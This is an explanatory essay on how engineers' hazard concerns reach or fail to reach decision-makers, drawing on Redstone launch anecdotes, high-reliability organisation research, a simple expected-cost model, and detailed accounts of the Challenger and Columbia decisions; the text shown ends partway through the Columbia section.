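# Raising hazard concerns before an accident: spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and AI developers

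## How a hazard concern reaches a decision

A hazard, as used here, is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. A hazard concern is a statement by someone inside an organisation that equipment, a system or a plan could cause serious harm, and it is useful only before that harm occurs. Rocket engineers, airline pilots and reactor operators raise such concerns, and more recently so have researchers at companies that develop artificial intelligence. Some of these concerns prevent an accident, while others have no effect. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and other disasters, but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the common view of these disasters as freak accidents.

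### Two rewarded reports

Writers on safety often tell two stories in which someone admitted a mistake and was rewarded. Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who ran missile development for the US Army, told one of them in the first issue of a trade magazine, Missiles and Rockets (1956). An early Redstone missile had failed in mid-flight. Engineers used radio data to narrow the fault to one area, but they had tested that area so thoroughly in the laboratory that every explanation sounded forced. The team settled on the most likely theory and began a fix. Then an engineer from the firing crew told von Braun that, while tightening a connection before the launch, he had touched a contact with his screwdriver, causing a spark. The system had checked out normally afterwards, so he had thought no more about it. A quick study indicated that the spark had caused the failure. Von Braun called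 off the fix and sent the engineer a bottle of champagne to show everyone that honesty is rewarded.

The story has changed with retelling. Alex McCool, a propulsion engineer who worked under von Braun, remembered an unconnected wire and a bottle of scotch, which von Braun stayed to help drink. He told this version in *Alex McCool* (1998), an oral-history interview at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), but said the drink might have been champagne. Von Braun's own account, published about three years after the first Redstone flew, deserves more trust.

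Veterans of the launch crew in Florida recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *Light This Candle* that Kurt Debus, who ran the crew, also made a practice of not punishing people who admitted mistakes. A rocket on the pad once lost power and then regained it for no apparent reason. A janitor admitted that he had unplugged a cable while cleaning and plugged it back in, and his admission saved the crew from replacing all the cables. His employer, a contractor, was going to fire him until Debus told the firm not to. In November 1960, another Redstone rose four inches and settled back on the pad because a technician had shaved down an electrical plug to make it fit. He admitted it and received a commendation.

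In the other famous story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported a lost tool. All aircraft were grounded, because a jet engine can suck in a loose object and fail, and the sailor received a commendation. Much of the story's fame comes from a 1999 paper by the organisational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, as summarised by Psych Safety, a website about speaking up at work. The story probably originated in *The arrogance of optimism*, a Berkeley working paper by Landau and Chisholm (1988). The story is weaker evidence than von Braun's first-hand account.

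The sailor spoke before anything had gone wrong, and so raised a hazard concern in the full sense. The Redstone engineer spoke after the missile had failed, which makes his report an incident report, one that supplies facts about an event that has already happened. It prevented von Braun's shops from building a wrong repair into missiles already under construction. Neither of them engaged in public whistleblowing, which means taking the matter outside the organisation, to the press or the public.

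Both of them also confessed to a slip of their own, and a manager can thank someone for that fairly easily, especially when the confession solves a puzzle. It is harder to object to a plan that one's superiors want to carry out, and harder for them to reward the objection.

### Four steps

Someone must notice a hazard, report it, and get a hearing from a person with authority, who must then decide what to do about it. The process can fail at any of these four steps.

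The Redstone engineer's concern was nearly lost at the start, because he saw the spark but at first dismissed it when the tests that followed were normal. In an interview with Coutu, an editor at the Harvard Business Review, Weick described the opposite case, in which operators in a nuclear control room take note when an automatic system does not respond quite as expected. Success makes this kind of attention harder to keep up. *Set Aside That Optimism If We Want to Avoid Disaster*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece written after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, describes a "law of increasing optimism", by which people conclude that failure will not come because it has not come so far. State officials and local residents had only briefly opposed the elimination of a spill-response team. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for a related process, in which people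 gradually accept a departure from requirements because earlier departures did no visible harm.

A person who notices a hazard may still say nothing. The janitor at Cape Canaveral nearly lost his job for speaking. That would have been retaliation, which means harm to a person's job, pay, standing or prospects because they raised a concern. Von Braun, writing from the manager's side in Missiles and Rockets, said that a member of a risky project wants to know that management will back him if he takes a personal risk and something goes wrong.

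The person who receives a report often lacks the power to act on it. A supervisor may sympathise with a concern but have no authority to hold a launch. The concern then needs escalation, which means taking it to people with more authority because the level below has not resolved it. Hazard concerns have to take the same upward route that von Braun wanted for good ideas. He wanted communication to run continuously both up and down the organisation. He wrote that more good ideas began at the working level than among managers, who were almost continuously busy with planning, budgets and contracts, and that a team would decline if those ideas did not reach the top.

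At the last step, the person in charge understands the concern and chooses whether to proceed. Proceeding is not always a mistake, since every launch carries some risk. But that person is under production pressure, meaning that schedule, cost and competition weigh against stopping. Von Braun's article with the champagne story illustrates this pressure. He argued that the country could develop a major missile only on a crash basis, because a system that took longer than five years to reach the troops was likely to be obsolete by then. He also wrote that when he asked a scientist how long a project would take, the scientist answered, "Two years. But if you rush me it may take three."

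### What stopping costs and what speaking costs

Smithsonian magazine also recounts how Debus had to weigh such a delay in 1961. On 31 January a Redstone carried a chimpanzee named Ham into space. Ham came back safely, but the rocket had accelerated too much, and Debus wanted one more flawless test before he put a man on board. This angered the capsule team, which wanted to go ahead, and Alan Shepard, the astronaut waiting to fly. The Soviet Union launched Yuri Gagarin on 12 April, 19 days after the extra test, and Shepard lost the chance to be the first human in space. His own flight in May went perfectly. The loss from the delay was plain to everyone, but nobody could tell whether the extra test had prevented an accident.

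A small calculation shows what a decision of this kind turns on. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a launch carries a 5% chance of a loss worth $1 billion, and that a delay to repair the fault would cost $10 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million, which is more than $10 million, so the organisation should stop. In general it should stop when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the loss, L its size and C the cost of delay. Dividing both sides by L gives the probability at which stopping begins to pay: C/L, here 1%. This assumes that the repair removes the hazard entirely. If the repair only halved the risk, the delay would save $25 million in expectation and would still be worth its price.

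In practice, the manager does not know p exactly. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.5% to 5%. If the people who want to launch must show that the launch is safe, meaning that p is below 1%, they cannot, and the rocket stays on the ground. If the objector must show that the launch is unsafe, meaning that p is above 1%, the objector cannot do so either, and the rocket flies. The evidence and the threshold are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because the burden of proof is on the proponents in the first case and on the objector in the second. When the evidence about a launch or release is thin, as it usually is for a new system, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than anyone's estimate of the risk.

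Suppose the engineer who knows about the fault has told no one. Preventing the loss would be worth $500,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone with authority will hear her and stop the launch. Her expected benefit from speaking is 0.05 × 0.10 × $500,000, or $2,500. She also sees a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost her $100,000 in pay and prospects, an expected cost of $20,000. On these figures, it is rational for her to stay silent. Her report would have been worth $4 million to the organisation, which is 10% of the $40 million it gains by stopping. The organisation forgoes that sum because speaking would leave her an expected $17,500 worse off.

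Either of two changes would be enough to make her speak. If she were certain of a hearing, her expected benefit would rise to $25,000, more than her expected cost of $20,000. If the chance of retaliation fell to 2%, her expected cost would fall to $2,000, less than her expected benefit of $2,500 with a poor chance of being heard. The champagne matters for this reason. One bottle is a trivial payment to one engineer, but everyone else on the team who hears about it has reason to lower their own estimate of the risk of being honest. Psychologists call the resulting state psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members who speak up or admit errors will not be punished or humiliated.

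The model shows that an organisation can employ only sensible and decent people and still fail to hear about a hazard that it would gladly have paid to remove. The model is crude, because many people speak out of duty even when its calculation favours silence, and others keep quiet even when speaking would do them no harm.

### High-reliability organisations and their critics

Some organisations seem to get concerns through all four steps routinely. Research on them began partly as a response to *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow published after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. According to Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators then set out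 to learn how organisations with dangerous technology avoid accidents. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers, the electrical grid and air traffic control. They used the term "high-reliability organisation" for one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its exposure would suggest.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld drew five attributes from these studies in their 1999 paper. In Dietterich's summary they are:

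- *Preoccupation with failure.* Staff report all mistakes and study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm and did not, by luck or by a last remaining safeguard. They treat a run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- *Reluctance to simplify interpretations.* Managers bring together people with different training and hold frequent adversarial reviews, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
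- *Sensitivity to operations.* A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing, and keeps checking whether the known inputs account for it.
- *Commitment to resilience.* Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
- *Under-specification of structures.* Any person can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads through the whole organisation in the hope that the right expert will see it. Ellis, in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*, lists this attribute as "deference to expertise".

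The last of these bears most directly on hazard concerns, because it removes most of the steps between reporting a hazard and deciding what to do about it. The sailor with the lost tool did not have to persuade one officer after another. This approach also depends on the others, and rules alone cannot establish it. Psych Safety points out that it works only where people of low status can act on what they notice without waiting for permission.

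In a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006), La Porte holds that such organisations must strive equally for production and safety, so none of this means putting safety above everything else. A space agency fails if it never launches, just as it does if it has accidents.

Perrow's objection concerns two structural properties, not just bad management. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot follow, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe the resulting dilemma. Decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces the complexity but tightens the coupling. No organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, so a large one will always keep some of the complexity or coupling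 that makes accidents inevitable.

High-reliability theorists reply that an organisation can leave decisions to the people on the spot and still centralise its goals and culture, so that people who decide separately still decide alike. Williams and Yampolskiy also report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two camps by taking time into account. An accident may be inevitable in the long run but not happen within the system's working life, in which case its inevitability has no practical importance. Meanwhile, practice drifts away from written procedure. High-reliability theory describes the period in which an organisation resists this drift. Perrow's theory applies when the drift has gone far and an emergency suddenly requires everyone to coordinate closely again.

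The political scientist Scott Sagan made a different criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined how the United States handled its nuclear weapons and found a string of near misses behind an apparently excellent safety record. He argued that organisations learn less from near misses than the optimists suppose, because the people who would be blamed have reasons to hide them. La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had described how a few organisations worked and had never promised that good organisation could rule out accidents.

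That answer is fair, but it limits what the theory can claim. If an accident only ever proves that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. The researchers also chose their cases for their good records, and a list of what successful organisations have in common does not show which features made them successful. I think Sagan's point about blame holds up best, judging by the arithmetic alone, because it describes people across a whole institution making the same calculation as the silent engineer.

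Scholars dispute whether NASA counts as a high-reliability organization, and they study its failures as much as its methods. Seventeen astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and the losses of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In a NASA volume, La Porte sets out what high reliability would require of the agency, and Vaughan describes how the strong technical culture of the Apollo years gave way, under tight budgets and ambitious goals, to a "culture of production". Unlike a carrier deck or a power station, the shuttle was experimental, though NASA treated it as operational. Every mission brought anomalies in many of its parts, so everybody had learned to expect such reports from engineers.

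## Challenger, 1986: an engineering objection withdrawn overnight

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed and hot gas escaped. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, had worried about these seals for months. On the evening before the launch they advised NASA not to fly, but their managers withdrew the advice before midnight.

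### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster held its fuel in four stacked steel cases connected by "field joints". Two rubber O-rings lay in grooves around each joint, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first (primary) ring into the gap and close it. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary leaked.

Thiokol pressurised a case with water in 1977 and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. The metal surfaces bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, and the secondary ring could lose contact. To maintain the seal, the rubber had to spring out and follow the metal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary ring would seal if needed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, would be less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and would have only a slight chance after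 that.

In those years NASA's engineers objected and Thiokol reassured them. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of catastrophic failure, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Another Marshall engineer asked for a design correction in a 1977 memo to Alex McCool.

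In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

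### How damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the next flight readiness review, where NASA managers decide whether a mission may launch. When erosion reappeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and pointed out that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. Further tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Erosion was originally a sign that the design was wrong, but managers now asked only whether it stayed within the limit.

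One of NASA's precautions made the erosion more common. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. In 1984 they raised the pressure on the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a bad seal. The air also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, accepted in testimony that the check could cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

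The flight of January 1985 launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, inspected the recovered boosters and found that soot had passed the primary ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leakage more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its analysis was 18 pages long, but NASA headquarters saw only a single page, which did not mention temperature.

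Thiokol then squeezed O-ring rubber between metal plates and moved the plates apart about as fast as a real joint opens. A real joint had less than a second to seal. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had started to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone solves the problem or explains why it will not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required the constraint to be reported to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, but the Rogers Commission found no mention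 of it or the waivers in any flight readiness briefing.

Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July. He argued that if a field joint failed in the way the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and people could die. He asked for a dedicated team. Lund announced one three weeks later, but it never had enough people or priority. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the motor project, opened his October report with the word "HELP!" and complained of resistance from other departments. He also told his fellow team members that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this view, Ebeling answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

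In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear old items from its list of problems, and Thiokol's Brian Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring problem while he was still working on it. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch.

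### The evening of 27 January

High winds had stopped an attempt to launch on the 27th. At about 1 p.m. Florida time, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center raised the issue first, asking a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold forecast for the next morning. Ebeling gathered Boisjoly and other engineers in Utah, and they were worried. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who found that forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. McDonald told Ebeling to involve Lund and said that the decision should be made by engineers, not programme managers. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed almost hour by hour.

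At 5:45 p.m. a first conference call linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to want a delay until at least noon. He urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston. Reinartz had heard the same call but thought it raised only questions that needed looking into. He did not tell Aldrich, and later confirmed to the Commission that this was his own decision.

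The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder and slower to seal, and compared it with pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Slower sealing would use up the short period in which the secondary ring could still help. When someone asked him to put a number on the risk, he could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with past flights. Someone else objected that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, and Boisjoly answered that the 53°F flight had leaked far more. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

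Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster declined to recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. By his own account, he also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

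Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's private discussion lasted about thirty. Accounts differ on whether NASA demanded the break. In earlier testimony to the Rogers Commission, McDonald had said that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, but Mulloy insisted that the company had asked for the break. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the cases, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice-president then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion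 yet seen, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line answered. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. At the launch site, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown the motor outside the range it was qualified for. They told him it was not his concern.

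Lund testified about why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it could not. He realized only days later that the burden of proof had moved to the objectors. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out how heavy this burden was. Five of the six field joints held on launch day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

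Rockwell, which built the orbiter, met the same difficulty the next morning over ice on the launch tower. Its representatives said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a caution rather than a request to stop the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove a launch was unsafe.

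### Who was never told

NASA certified a launch in stages. Contractors reported to project managers such as Mulloy and Reinartz, who reported to Aldrich in Houston, who reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection before the launch. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference call, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. The Commission learned this after hours of testimony in which no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

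At about 11:30 p.m., minutes after the call had ended, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained the omission by saying that the project level had raised and resolved the question, and that no launch rule had been broken. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had been concerned and was now satisfied. Lucas was not in the chain that approved launches and did not pass this on. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported his defence that the "reporting chain" did not require him to. General Donald Kutyna, a commissioner, said that after a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing might fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

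The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known. Such a statement is easy to make after an accident, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and settle them internally. The warning about cold never reached the officials above them, but Marshall and Thiokol had briefed headquarters on O-ring erosion in August 1985, recommending that flights continue. The Commission judged that this briefing alone should have led to repairs before the next flight.

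### The temperature data

That night, the managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. The seven flights with damage to a field joint had joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Taken alone, that list shows damage in both cold and warm weather.

The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are added, because all 17 of them flew at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission counted damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, which is 15%, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Suppose that damage had nothing to do with temperature, so that chance alone picked the seven damaged flights out of 24. The coldest flight would be among them with probability 7/24. Given that, the next coldest would be among the remaining six with probability 6/23, and so on:

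7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 35/10,626

This is about 0.3%, or one chance in 300.

The engineers had several reasons for not presenting the data this way. They had only an afternoon to prepare, some of their charts were handwritten, and Boisjoly had taken one unchanged from an earlier briefing. People who investigate damage collect damaged parts, and flights with clean O-rings left them none to examine. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had ever made a count of flights, and the engineers' argument didn't require one, since it rested on how rubber behaves in the cold and on staying within past experience.

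The calculation is much easier to make after the accident, when everyone knows which variable to look at. An analyst who tried twenty unrelated variables would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one with a result this striking. The count also depends on what the analyst includes. The boosters from one early flight sank, so nobody knows whether their seals were damaged. All four cold flights came after the increase in leak-check pressure, which itself made damage more common. Nozzle joints were damaged at almost every temperature. The table repeats the calculation under different choices, using the Commission's list of flights.

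| Flights and joints counted | Flights with damage | Chance that all four coldest are among them |
|---|---|---|
| All flights, field joints | 7 of 24 | 0.3% |
| Without the flight whose boosters sank | 7 of 23 | 0.4% |
| Only flights with the 200-pound leak check | 6 of 15 | 1.1% |
| All flights, field and nozzle joints | 14 of 24 | 9% |

Few statisticians would find the last row persuasive. But there was good reason to look at the field joints separately, because their secondary seal was the doubtful one. Thiokol had also named temperature as a factor in February 1985, and its tests on the rubber had supported the idea by June, so temperature was not picked out only after the accident. The figures do not show the chance of a disaster, because they measure damage, which every earlier flight had survived, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

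Under the rule set out earlier, a launch should wait when p × L exceeds C. For a delay until the afternoon, C was very small compared with L, the loss of a shuttle and its crew, so even a small probability of that loss justified waiting. But Mulloy was thinking about a general limit of 53°F, which could have stopped launches for much of the winter. He and the engineers were weighing delays of very different lengths, and nobody on the call discussed the two separately.

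### Drift or gamble?

Vaughan developed her idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each departure that does no harm becomes the standard against which people judge the next one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the gain from breaking a safety norm against the risk and knowingly take the chance. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules and believed the launch was safe.

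The years before 1986 fit her account well. Thiokol and Marshall analysed the erosion, wrote it up and accepted it through the proper reviews. The Rogers Commission concluded from testimony and letters of the time that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin. Engineers shared some of this confidence. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, and McDonald had signed the December letter that asked NASA to close the O-ring problem. While Thiokol's managers conferred in private, Hardy went over the data with his advisers at Marshall, and none of them disagreed with him. It would also have been strange for these managers to knowingly risk their careers and the lives of seven colleagues to launch on schedule.

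The argument that the launch decision was a gamble rests mainly on the events of the evening before. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The managers received no new flight data during the half-hour break. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by a safety consultancy, mentions a claim that the executives worried about their bid for a new booster contract. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, and said that junior engineers probably reacted to them more than managers did.

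Feynman called the pattern of decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", but his explanation is closer to Vaughan's than to an accusation of gambling. He said that each safe flight persuaded managers that the risk was lower and that they could lower the standard a little. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Only "had known" supports the charge that they gambled, since "should have known" allows that they were unaware of the hazard.

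Within a month of the accident, Boisjoly testified that he felt management was under great pressure to launch and had made "a very tough decision" with which he disagreed. He accepted that managers may hear an engineer out and then decide otherwise, but he objected that the meeting had required the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

Vaughan's account explains how erosion became tolerable between 1981 and 1985 better than it explains the final reversal. No earlier success had made launching at 31°F normal, and Thiokol's vice-president of engineering had just advised against it in writing. Pressure from a customer and an impossible burden of proof are enough to explain the reversal, even if nobody thought the shuttle would probably be lost.

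### What happened to the engineers

According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald learned after the launch that Reinartz had not passed on the engineers' concerns. McDonald told the Commission about the conference call, and Boisjoly and others then testified too. Thiokol took McDonald and Boisjoly off their work on the boosters. Rogers rebuked the company for this at a public hearing in May 1986, and members of Congress took up the engineers' cause. Thiokol later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, who said colleagues and managers had shunned him, left the company. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988.

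Thiokol's treatment of the two men followed their testimony to outsiders, and nothing in the Commission's account suggests that anyone punished them for arguing on the night. The outcome was still discouraging for their colleagues, because objecting inside the company had achieved nothing and the two engineers had lost their positions for telling the inquiry the truth. McDonald recovered his standing because a presidential commission and Congress were watching. An engineer who stops a launch that would have gone wrong doesn't have that outside attention.

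### Where the concern failed

Engineers noticed the hazard as early as 1977 and reported it many times, but Ebeling's view that shipments should stop never reached anyone who could have stopped them. The night before the launch, Lund and Kilminster effectively had a veto, because Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, but they gave it up. Reinartz and Mulloy then treated the withdrawn objection as resolved and did not tell Aldrich or Moore, who had both asked to be called about any new problem. Boisjoly could have called them himself only by bypassing his own vice-president and his company's customer, and NASA did not create a formal procedure for such dissent until after it lost Columbia.

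## Columbia, 2003, and the formal dissent procedure NASA built afterwards

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned from a 16-day flight, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Over the following days, they and their managers made three requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. NASA managers ended all three without asking the engineers who were analysing the damage whether they needed the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of these requests.

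### Foam as an accepted risk

Foam was never supposed to come off the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) quotes the original design requirement, which ruled out any shedding of ice or other debris that would endanger the crew or the vehicle. Tanks shed foam anyway, and the shuttles came home with damaged heat-resistant tiles, which technicians replaced.

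In October 2002, foam broke off the bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that held the shuttle's nose to the tank, and dented the cover of an electronics box on a booster. At the next flight readiness review, the tank's managers argued that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. Other officials objected to the phrase and insisted on "accepted risk", because the danger was not zero. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, asked for a hazard assessment. The flight under review went ahead as planned, and Columbia's was next.

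Vaughan's normalisation of deviance fits this history closely. The Board added that such a process is hard to reverse, because anyone who called foam a safety-of-flight issue in January 2003 would have contradicted the programme's most rigorous review, held one mission earlier. Many of the same people had taken part in that review.

Linda Ham chaired the mission management team, the group of managers responsible for a shuttle in flight. She looked up the argument for flying after the October strike and told her superior by e-mail that it "was lousy then and still is". But the Board thought she was mainly concerned about the next mission. If the argument was unsound, NASA's rules required delaying that mission, which could set back the International Space Station.

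### Three requests for photographs

According to a NASA case study (2011), the foam came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It was 21 to 27 inches long and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. None of the film showed the damage clearly, and one camera that might have helped was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. The US military, however, could photograph a shuttle in orbit.

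| Date (January 2003) | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Bob Page, head of the group that examined launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center | Hale called the military on the 22nd, and NASA cancelled within 90 minutes |
| Tuesday 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked the military what a request would involve, and Ham ended the matter the next day |
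| Tuesday 21 | Rodney Rocha, for the engineers analysing the strike | Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering directorate | Shack passed on word that the managers responsible for the orbiter were not asking for images |

Hale called without Ham's permission, and the officer he reached was not the designated contact for such requests. Hale then asked mission control to submit an official request. Meanwhile, Austin told Ham what he and Hale had started. Ham asked several senior managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and each said no. At 8:30 a.m., NASA's liaison officer told the military that its help was no longer needed. A liaison officer later e-mailed the military to ask that future requests go through "official channels".

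Ham never put her question to the engineers studying the damage, and she later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures. The engineers belonged to a Debris Assessment Team, which Rocha led for NASA and Pam Madera for United Space Alliance. Under NASA's written procedures, the team should have become a "tiger team", with defined duties and a place under the programme's managers. Nobody gave it that status, so no manager took responsibility for its work. Its members hardly saw the mission's managers, so they sent their request through Rocha's directorate. This made the pictures seem merely useful to engineers, when the team thought them essential to judging whether Columbia could land safely.

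The team then took the cancellation as a direct and final refusal of its own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call. A United Space Alliance manager told Madera that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the photographs it needed to find out how serious the damage was.

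### The e-mail Rocha did not send

Rocha was NASA's designated chief engineer for the shuttle's thermal protection. On Sunday 19 January he asked by e-mail whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Two days later he wrote to Shack, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" On the 22nd, after reading Shack's reply, he drafted another e-mail in which he called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and warned of "potentially grave hazards". He also reminded his readers of the NASA safety posters that urged staff to speak up about anything unsafe.

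He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had raised the matter with Shack and would defer to management's judgement.

The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own part of NASA. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree and he could not persuade them without definitive data. Conte and a colleague mentioned Rocha's concern anyway to a flight director, who checked with a senior colleague and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". That afternoon the Debris Assessment Team discussed adding a slide about images to its presentation, but eventually dropped the idea.

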